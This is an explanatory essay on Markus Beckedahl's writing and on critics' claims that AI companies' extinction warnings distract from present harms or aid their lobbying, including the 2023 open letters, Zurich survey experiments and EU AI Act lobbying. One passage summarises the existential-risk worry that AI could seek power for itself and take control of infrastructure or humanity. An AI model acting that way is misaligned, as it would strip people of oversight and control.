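# Markus Beckedahl on AI companies' warnings of catastrophe

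## Who Markus Beckedahl is and what the argument says

Markus Beckedahl is a German journalist and digital-rights campaigner who founded the news site netzpolitik.org and co-founded re:publica, a yearly conference in Berlin on the internet and society. His subject is the power that large technology companies hold over public debate and public institutions. Since 2023, leaders of AI companies have warned repeatedly that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Critics answer that these warnings distract from the damage AI already does and help the companies in disputes over regulation. Much of Beckedahl's writing provides a basis for that criticism. Searches found no text or talk in which he makes it himself, but they barely covered his interviews, so he may have done so. For now, any account of his position on the warnings has to be partly reconstructed from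 what he has published on platform owners, regulation and democracy.

### Career and surroundings

Beckedahl launched netzpolitik.org in 2002. In *Jenseits der Plattformlogik* ("Beyond the Logic of Platforms"), Beckedahl (2026) looks back on 20 years of building it from a hobby blog into a newsroom of almost 20 people. The first re:publica conference followed in 2007, and he still heads its curation, according to IFA Berlin's speaker biography, *Markus Beckedahl*. In 2010 he helped to found Digitale Gesellschaft ("Digital Society"), an association that campaigns for civil rights online.

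His newest organisation, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy), is small and dates from 2025. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) shows donations of between 290,000 and 300,000 euros for 2025, about nine tenths from one foundation, the Demokratie-Stiftung Campact. Lobbying took up a tenth of one full-time post. The centre says its overriding aim is to limit the structural power of Big Tech companies in Germany.

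These organisations belong to a loose movement of associations, hackers, lawyers and journalists who treat data protection and freedom from surveillance as civil rights. A joint paper of March 2025, "Digitale Brandmauer" ("digital firewall"), from the Chaos Computer Club (2025), Germany's best-known hackers' association, lists 24 organisations, among them Digitale Gesellschaft, Amnesty International and the refugee group PRO ASYL. The movement fights state surveillance and platform monopolies, promotes open networks, and shames privacy offenders with a yearly mock prize, the BigBrotherAwards. It sees AI as a new case of these older concerns. In December 2025 the journal of FIfF (2025), an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, ran an issue on Big Tech's greed for power and money, with an article on the dangerous image of an "AI arms race". The AI index page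 (*Schlagwort*) on netzpolitik.org links to reporting on the electricity that data centres use and on the German government's plan to relax their efficiency rules.

### The two essays

Beckedahl's fullest recent statement is *Die Entkernung der Demokratie* ("The Hollowing-Out of Democracy") (Beckedahl, 2025), published in September 2025 in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. He developed it from a keynote he gave that June to Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists. *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*, published in February 2026 in the media-ethics journal *Communicatio Socialis*, reuses long passages from it and is blunter in places.

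Both essays start from the premise that a few companies, some of them owned by single individuals, control the spaces in which people inform themselves and argue. In the *Blätter* essay, Beckedahl adds, without giving a source, that 99 per cent of the computers in public administration run on Microsoft and that more than 80 per cent of people in Germany use WhatsApp. He calls the platforms gatekeepers, censors and "architects of discourse". His main example is X, formerly Twitter, where he once had over 400,000 followers and no longer posts. He accuses its owner, Elon Musk, of manipulating the ranking of posts to favour Musk's own account, including during the campaign in which Musk backed Donald Trump.

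Beckedahl then turns from ownership to law. He writes in the 2026 essay that owners who also prevent good regulation have "double power", over the infrastructure and over what politics can do about it. He cites the Facebook whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams, who alleges that the company's board discussed boosting parties such as the far-right AfD in countries like Germany to get a friendlier regulatory climate. Beckedahl asks how anyone outside would know that this has not already happened. This is a fair question about secrecy, but it isn't evidence that the company did so. His evidence on enforcement is stronger, as he points out that Ireland is the main supervisor of the big companies under European data-protection law and also earns a lot of money from hosting them.

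AI takes up little room in either essay, and neither mentions OpenAI or Anthropic. Beckedahl spends a few sentences on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. He considers it an imperfect law but "better than nothing", and says politicians are weakening it before it can take effect. He asks for stronger laws against deepfakes, which people increasingly use against journalists, and for rules that would open platforms' content filtering to inspection. The *Blätter* essay also has a long passage on Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software. Beckedahl describes how Musk's DOGE team copied vast amounts of data from US agencies, and he cites reports in *Wired* and by CNN that the authorities use such data to organise deportations. Police forces in several German states already use Palantir's software.

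Beckedahl writes that people must stop treating dystopias as hypothetical, and he wants civil society to prepare for worst-case scenarios. In his own scenario, the AfD wins power in a German state, replaces the heads of agencies, and inherits surveillance software and data that earlier governments collected for other purposes. The danger comes from the people who would control the software and data. Most warnings about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, are instead about machines that nobody controls. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on that risk and describe the central worry as AI that seeks power for itself and takes control of critical infrastructure or humanity as a whole.

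### The argument, and how much of it is Beckedahl's

The argument about catastrophe warnings begins with who issues them. The usual examples are the pause letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4; the extinction statement of May 2023, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war; and the calls by AI company leaders in 2026 to slow down. After the 2026 calls, Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, an article in the Berlin daily *taz*, that experts did not think altruism was behind the request. Applying Beckedahl's views to any of these texts is a reconstruction.

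The next step in the argument is that the warnings leave out the harm AI systems and their makers already do through discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour or disinformation, and the question of who owns the systems. Beckedahl himself states a general premise for this step, that a few companies influence which topics count as "relevant" at all. He also describes journalists as generalists with too little time, many of them too ashamed to admit what they do not understand about technology. As an example of misdirected attention, he writes in the *Blätter* essay that many media fell for the US government's framing of DOGE as a drive for savings, when the real object was the data.

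Beckedahl's argument about platforms is harder to extend to AI companies' warnings than it looks. The owner of a social network can push a topic up or down in the ranking of posts, but the head of an AI company who signs a statement can't do that and depends on editors and politicians to take it up. Musk and Google are in both businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not grow powerful by running a public forum. Their warnings have to get attention through prestige and news value, and Beckedahl says little about either in his essays beyond the remark on overstretched journalists.

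The third step is that the companies gain. Beckedahl's phrase "double power" comes close to this, but he does not list catastrophe warnings among the ways owners hold off regulation. He blames the weakening of the AI Act on the slogan of cutting red tape. He blames the timid enforcement of other digital laws on American pressure in trade talks and on the European Commission's role as both regulator and trade negotiator. These causes could operate alongside catastrophe warnings, but they could also explain weak regulation on their own.

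Beckedahl would instead enforce existing laws, add new ones, and break up Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would also build alternatives in public hands, and proposes that Germany's public broadcasters spend ten per cent of their budget on technology that no corporation controls. His centre turned part of this into a plan in *Für ein souveränes Internet* (2025) ("For a Sovereign Internet"). The federal government would spend tens of millions of euros on the Fediverse, a network of independent social platforms that exchange posts through a shared open standard, and every ministry that uses social media would have to use at least one open platform. On AI itself, the centre's most specific demand concerns a present harm from companion chatbots, which respond to a user's emotions and personal needs over a continuing conversation. In a paper sent to members of parliament and the digital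 ministry in May 2026, the centre asked for legal changes against flattery, simulated intimacy and addictive design in these chatbots.

Beckedahl also wants to win back from Big Tech what he calls *Erzählmacht*, the power to tell the story of digitalisation. This goal is his programme's most direct link to the criticism of catastrophe warnings, because a prediction that AI may destroy humanity is a story about the digital future, and company leaders are among those telling it.

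### Two claims and their tests

Critics often treat two claims as one. The diversion claim is that catastrophe warnings draw public and political attention away from present harms and corporate power. The regulatory-strategy claim is that these warnings help companies weaken, delay or shape regulation. An article in The Nation, an American magazine, makes both claims in one paragraph. It calls the shift to existential threats a sleight of hand and says it lets companies "dictate the terms of regulation" and protect incumbents. Either claim could be true without the other. Newspapers might focus on catastrophe and neglect present harms without any company gaining a regulatory advantage. A company might also use fear of catastrophe to obtain convenient rules while coverage of discrimination and surveillance continues as before.

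The diversion claim is about attention, which can be tracked through press coverage, parliamentary questions, research grants and the wording of bills. It would gain support if attention to present harms fell after a prominent warning, or if legislators dropped a provision on discrimination and cited extinction as more urgent. It would lose support if attention to present harms and catastrophic risk rose together, or if the legislators who took up catastrophic risk also passed rules on present harms. A simple count before and after is weak evidence either way, because coverage of present harms might have grown faster without the warning. The claim also assumes that attention is scarce enough for one topic to crowd out another, but a frightening topic can bring new readers and money to related topics.

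Corporate promises complicate the test further. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Authoritarian AI dystopia poses existential threat to democracy if left unchallenged*, the journalist Karen Hao argued at re:publica in 2026 that the hopeful story about generative AI came largely from the companies that gain from it and hides their power. The argument is Hao's, and Beckedahl's role as curator doesn't show that he agrees with it. But if promises of better healthcare and cleaner air also hide corporate power, they could have caused any fall in attention to that power after 2023. A fair test has to separate their effect from that of the warnings of catastrophe.

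The evidence for the regulatory-strategy claim is in lobbying papers, minutes and the text of laws. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with American cigarette makers, who decided in 1953 to respond to findings about smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril writes that AI companies do something radically different, flooding the debate with possible future risks. The Nation describes another mechanism, in which dangerous technology requires rules that only wealthy firms can satisfy. If the purpose is delay, a successful strategy leads to fewer or later rules, whereas a successful strategy to keep rivals out leads to more rules that are expensive to follow.

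To test the claim that the warnings are strategic, a critic has to specify the expected gain before looking at the result, because otherwise any outcome could count as confirmation. The claim would gain support if a company cited extinction in a lobbying paper and got the exemption or licensing scheme it asked for. It would lose support if warnings helped bring about binding duties that the same companies had opposed, or if the firms that lobbied hardest against regulation were the ones that played down the danger. Proving that a company warned *in order to* gain requires further evidence, such as internal documents, because people can profit from a warning they sincerely believe.

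### Motive and truth

Even if both claims are correct, the risk could still be real. A seller of flood insurance profits from talk of floods, but that doesn't affect whether the river rises. A motive changes how much weight the speaker's word deserves. How far a company's warning should move a listener depends on the chance of hearing it if the risk is serious, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk is not. If the company would issue the warning in either case, the ratio is 1 and the warning carries no information. The listener then has to rely on other evidence, and has no new reason to think the risk is small.

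People with less to sell have also warned of catastrophe. In Heil's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial Intelligence out of Control?"), the German writer Karl von Wendt points to scientists who have signed such warnings, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their signatures do not prove the warnings right. Bareis and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether AI could outgrow human control at all, and scientists have their own reputations and research programmes to protect. But the suspicion about company profits does not apply to them, so a critic who wants to dismiss their warning has to answer its content. The same is true of Beckedahl's critics. His centre raises donations to limit Big Tech's power, but that interest is no argument against what he writes about Ireland or Palantir.

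The independence also holds in the other direction, since a true warning can crowd out another true warning. But calling a warning a "distraction" implies a judgement about importance, which can't be settled by counting newspaper articles. Much of the disagreement over distraction is really about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is likely within decades will see a shift of attention towards it as overdue, while someone who thinks it fanciful will see the same shift as a loss.

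Beckedahl takes no position on the size of the risk in either essay, and his criticism of the companies does not require one. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take seriously both current risks and long-term risks from very powerful AI. But they object that extreme positions about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, get in the way of effective governance. Beckedahl could hold that view, or think the risk is imaginary, without contradicting what he has written about who owns the platforms.

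## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In March more than 1,000 people signed its call for a six-month halt, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The trade site All About Industries lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work the pause would have interrupted, did not sign.

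The letter covered more than existential risk. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, a hostile essay from a design school in Karlsruhe, quotes the letter's four central questions. They concern machines flooding the public with propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Critics count disinformation as a present harm, so the signatories included at least one such harm alongside the remote ones.

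The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". This time the company leaders signed. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among some 350 names. The academics included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had resigned from Google in early May.

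There is much more reason to suspect company motives behind the extinction statement than behind the pause letter. A pause would have delayed the leading laboratories by half a year, and the people who ran them did not sign the letter. Musk did, but he started a rival to OpenAI that same year and stood to gain from a delay. The extinction statement proposed no deadline, law or limit on training, so a chief executive could sign it without harming the business.

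### Reactions in Berlin

Beckedahl is not known to have commented publicly on either text, so the criticism that follows comes from other people. Around the time of the pause letter, he talked with the researcher Theresa Züger on netzpolitik.org's podcast about how AI could serve the common good and what Germany might contribute.

The site he founded was scathing about the warnings. Its reply to the pause letter called the demand "bullshit" in several respects. A June 2023 commentary described the story that AI could destroy humanity as a staged deception meant mainly to make money, and as ideal marketing for technology companies. The summary of another article from those weeks said that the myth of an all-powerful AI serves to advance commercial surveillance, prevent regulation and hide the exploitation of workers. These writers accuse the companies of deliberate deception, but Beckedahl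 does not make that charge about predictions of catastrophe in his later essays.

On 5 June, six days after the extinction statement, Meredith Whittaker gave a keynote at re:publica. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal and formerly researched AI at Google. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, reported that she presented AI as the continuation of Big Tech's long assault on digital rights. Her examples were the underpaid people who label training data and the "indiscriminate siphoning of artistic work". In Meyer's paraphrase, she suspected an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and the scanning of private phones to threats that may never arrive. She also said there was no evidence that AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence or ever will be".

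Whittaker and Beckedahl are both concerned about surveillance and concentrated power, but her argument goes further. She judged the warnings false, a question he leaves open, and she also attacked the way companies make AI systems. He writes mainly about who owns the platforms and what governments do with data.

### The critics' case

Replies to the pause letter came quickly. TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), a 3 April interview with Urs Gasser, a governance scholar at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), deals with questions that the letter draws attention away from. About 3,000 people had signed the letter by then. Gasser discussed an "AI technical inspection agency", a proposal that concerns systems already on the market as much as future ones. In August, after the extinction statement, the linguist Bender (2023) argued in *AI Causes Real Harm.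 Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that effective regulation needs research into real harms, not "glorified press releases about existential risks".

A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 gave the most explicit account of how diversion might work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two mechanisms in it. Talk of an all-powerful technology spurs a race between nations, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, at the expense of people who know about other kinds of damage.

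The race mechanism is hard to establish. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom than any open letter. They make a similar objection to the second mechanism, since executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so while playing down risks. That objection is weaker because, even if executives had access to ministers anyway, a warning of extinction could still determine what they discussed.

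Whittaker makes a version of the argument that does not depend on investment or airtime. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she objects that existential arguments implicitly ask society to wait until the most privileged people are in danger before it takes a risk seriously. Low-wage workers are already suffering harm, and their losses look small next to extinction. If she is right, the warnings could do damage even if newspapers cover present harms as much as before, because a harm would have to be larger before it seemed to call for action. But the extinction statement doesn't ask anyone to wait, and extinction would kill low-wage workers too. Her objection is strongest against people who use the size of the future risk as a reason to postpone action on smaller, present harms.

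### Signatories with no company to protect

Like the scientists, other signatories had no AI company to protect. Swoboda and colleagues point to the politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society who signed the extinction statement. Heil's interview also mentions a later appeal, which the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and others signed shortly before the British government's AI summit in November 2023.

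Some people signed for reasons similar to the critics'. Holger Hoos, a German AI professor who signed the pause letter, said in the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI* that the pause should be used to find the weaknesses in current systems and work out what regulation they need. Hoos also had an interest, since he called for European investment in AI in the same interview.

The more than 350 signatures on the extinction statement also do not show that every signer expected extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and qualified his support two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023). He still thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because they act on the physical world and because a single flaw can compromise every system of the same type. But he expected new security risks to become visible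 long before they arrived, and concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

Critics argue that even sincere warnings can divert attention. Whittaker responded to Hinton's resignation in Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, where she holds that his warnings miss the point because the biggest risk comes from the corporations that control AI. Her argument does not depend on accusing him of greed, since an honest professor's warning gets as much news coverage as a chief executive's and may be more persuasive. *Narrative der Weltbeglückung*, a 2023 essay in Blätter, the monthly that later published Beckedahl, illustrates the effect. The essay stresses that the pause letter came from AI experts and not from the humanities departments that usually raise such alarms. It describes Hinton's fears as disturbing,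 and OpenAI's own refusal to rule the danger out as more disturbing still.

This answer defends the diversion claim but weakens the marketing charge. If Bengio and Hinton believe what they signed, the warnings cannot be purely a staged deception. Focusing on present harms, as the critics do, can also suit a large AI company. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

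### The survey experiments

The best direct evidence on diversion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

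Three of the four groups of participants read five headlines with short lead texts, on either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

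As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the diversion claim is right, ratings of present harms should fall at the same time. The table shows how the existential headlines affected those ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once.

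| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P = 0.00) | not measured | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

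Six of the seven estimates are positive, so concern about present harms rose, if it changed at all. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, where the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. But the third study differed in having no British participants and in asking people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title. In the University of Zurich's summary, Hoes likewise says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

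In the third study, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) got a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, while concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and want to know what mobilises people. Their finding makes it less likely that extinction has captured the public's attention, but critics can use it to make a different complaint, that campaigners have spent years on a message that doesn't work.

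The experiments have limits even as a test of public opinion. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the diversion claim is about months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of such coverage, so the experiments compared people with slightly different amounts of exposure. The researchers varied the subject of the headlines but did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a company leader.

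### Legislators and the press

Diversion of attention is more plausible in newsrooms and parliamentary committees than in opinion polls, because front pages and hearings are limited, while a survey participant can give every risk the top score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction about the Zurich results, which count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The paper contrasts these results with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

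*Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the *Nature* editorial, notes that extinction had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the lectern of the European Parliament's president. *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, a background paper for a discussion at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, recounts that leading members of the Parliament responded to the pause letter by calling for a global AI summit. But ChatGPT was already forcing them to rethink the AI Act, so the letter's own influence is hard to isolate.

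There is less evidence that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that included a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, and a conservative attempt to loosen the ban failed. The dispute over biometric surveillance was older than both texts, so the vote shows only that the warnings did not remove it from the agenda. Swoboda and colleagues give American examples. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

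Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction could occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His employer doesn't invalidate their examples, but the examples are a selection, and nobody knows how many more bills on present harms would have passed without the warnings. The same problem affects the 2023 analysis by Grunewald that they cite, which found that search interest and the funding of AI ethics organisations held steady or grew.

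The British summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk, is the critics' best example of that topic crowding out other concerns about AI. Swoboda and colleagues consider this emphasis normal for an international meeting, and compare it to a climate summit that gives global warming priority over habitat loss. But biodiversity has its own United Nations conferences, and the comparison would be more reassuring if discrimination and surveillance by AI also had their own summit.

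## The negotiation of the EU AI Act

Extensive records of lobbying over the AI Act make it possible to compare what AI companies said in public with what they asked for in private. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses, puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration, and leaves most AI almost unregulated. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, fitted this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem, mark an exam or screen job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds the model or on the one that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

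ChatGPT made this older question urgent. According to *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, the Council of member states proposed in late 2022 to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the act, went further and sought to classify as high-risk any system that writes complex texts without human oversight.

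### Beckedahl on the Act

Beckedahl's known statements on the Act are brief. In his September 2025 *Blätter* essay, he wrote that the AI Act and the EU's two platform laws came out of one of the biggest lobbying battles in the history of EU legislation. He does not say what the companies asked for. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis see the Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms.

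Beckedahl also expects the Act to be enforced as weakly as data protection law. The comparison is imperfect for general-purpose models, because the Commission, rather than Ireland, supervises their makers. But his complaint that the Commission is both regulator and trade negotiator applies directly to that supervision.

Neither essay discusses the Act's exceptions for surveillance, though Beckedahl's AfD scenario includes the biometric video surveillance that Germany's governing coalition wants to introduce. When the Parliament approved the Act, the AlgorithmWatch statement *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi, 2024) called its loopholes "glaring" and asked member states to close them. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the Parliament, objected that police could run facial recognition on recorded footage without a court's approval. She said this was not part of the December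 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

Member states had asked for broad exceptions for law enforcement and national security. They had their own reasons for wanting these powers, so extinction warnings are not needed to explain the exceptions.

### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels before it released ChatGPT. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time the following June, included the white paper and details from official records of the meetings.

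OpenAI mainly asked that general-purpose systems not count as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote about the predecessor of ChatGPT. It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for modest uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted companies to be able to make quick safety updates to their systems without first going through a long official assessment.

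The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it did not include the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But the position was not yet law, and it introduced duties for foundation models. Their makers would have to assess foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and makers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

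The result matched OpenAI's request, but that doesn't prove OpenAI caused it. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and conservatives such as the German MEP Axel Voss thought the broader rule would cover many harmless activities.

OpenAI's arguments matter more to the regulatory-strategy claim than its success does. It told officials that its precautions were "industry-leading" and that it feared its systems would be classed as high-risk by default. At a meeting on 31 March 2023, nine days after the pause letter, dangerous substances came up only as an example of something ChatGPT could be made to refuse to explain. The company was trying to reassure the regulators, and telling them that its technology might end humanity would have undercut its request for a lower risk category.

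In May 2023 Altman publicly asked for regulation, proposing to the US Congress that an agency license the most powerful AI systems. Later that month he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. This is good evidence of a double standard, though the white paper is eight months older than the testimony and the company may have changed its mind in between.

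### Meetings and position papers in 2023

Industry had far more access to legislators than its critics did. By 12 October 2023, members of the Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 185 of them, or two thirds, as meetings with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. About one in ten was with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

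The Parliament's busiest month was March, with 67 meetings. The pause letter appeared that month, but so did the proposal by Benifei and Tudorache, which gave companies a much more direct reason to ask for meetings. Meeting counts also don't show what the lobbyists said. The position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government are more useful for that.

Microsoft had told the Commission in March that the law should address "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Under that approach, a firm selling recruitment software would have most of the duties, and the maker of the underlying model would have very few. During the final negotiations, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Meta sent governments a 134-page table with new wording for dozens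 of articles. None of the passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from these papers mentions extinction.

In October the negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable" foundation models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. This position comes closest to the regulatory-strategy claim, because it would have freed all weaker models from duties and a fear of catastrophe would justify the same focus. But the rules would still have covered the models of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier, which would have put extra duties on the models that a person worried about extinction would most want to control. Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement in May.

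The most serious threat to these rules came from governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had hopes for the start-up Mistral AI and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how Cédric O, a former French digital minister working for Mistral, helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". This argument rests on the danger of Europe falling behind, and it is weaker if the technology might kill everyone.

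### What the final Act requires

The negotiators reached a deal in early December after almost three days of talks, according to Schwartmann and Köhler's *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports that fears that the three governments might still block the deal ended with a vote by the member states' representatives on 2 February 2024.

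The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Its preamble lists loss of human control and help with weapons among the possible risks, alongside discrimination and disinformation.

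The companies got some of what they had asked for.

| Request | Made by | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | OpenAI | Yes, a separate chapter with its own duties |
| No mention of independent experts | Microsoft | Largely, since makers may test their own models |
| No reporting on environmental impact | Google, Meta, Microsoft | In part, since makers must document energy use |
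| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Meta, Microsoft | No, makers must publish a summary of training data |
| No special tier for the most advanced models | Google | No, extra duties for models with systemic risk |

Outside this chapter, industry won a concession that matters more for present harms. A company whose product falls into a high-risk area can avoid the main duties if it concludes, under certain conditions, that the product poses no significant risk. Over a hundred civil-society organisations protested, and the Parliament's legal service warned that the plan gave producers too much discretion. The companies had argued that the high-risk categories were too broad. Uber, for instance, complained that they would cover all AI used in employment.

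### Did the warnings weaken the law?

In a 2026 account for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril argues that they did. By this account, "AI risks" used to mean documented problems, and official papers such as a 2016 US government report and a 2021 Commission document did not mention the collapse of society. Then, in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

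If the description is accurate, a sentence signed by company leaders reached the head of the Commission in less than four months. That is impressive evidence that it influenced political language, but the evidence that it influenced the law is much weaker. The negotiations that ended three months after the speech produced binding duties for the most capable models, and the Commission did not propose its major amendments until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Kayser-Bril identifies no provision that anyone dropped because extinction seemed more urgent. The article's precedent is Elon Musk's hyperloop, a proposed transport system that Kayser-Bril says Musk promoted to stop a Californian high-speed railway. But the hyperloop was an attractive promise, so it offers little guidance on how legislators respond to a threat.

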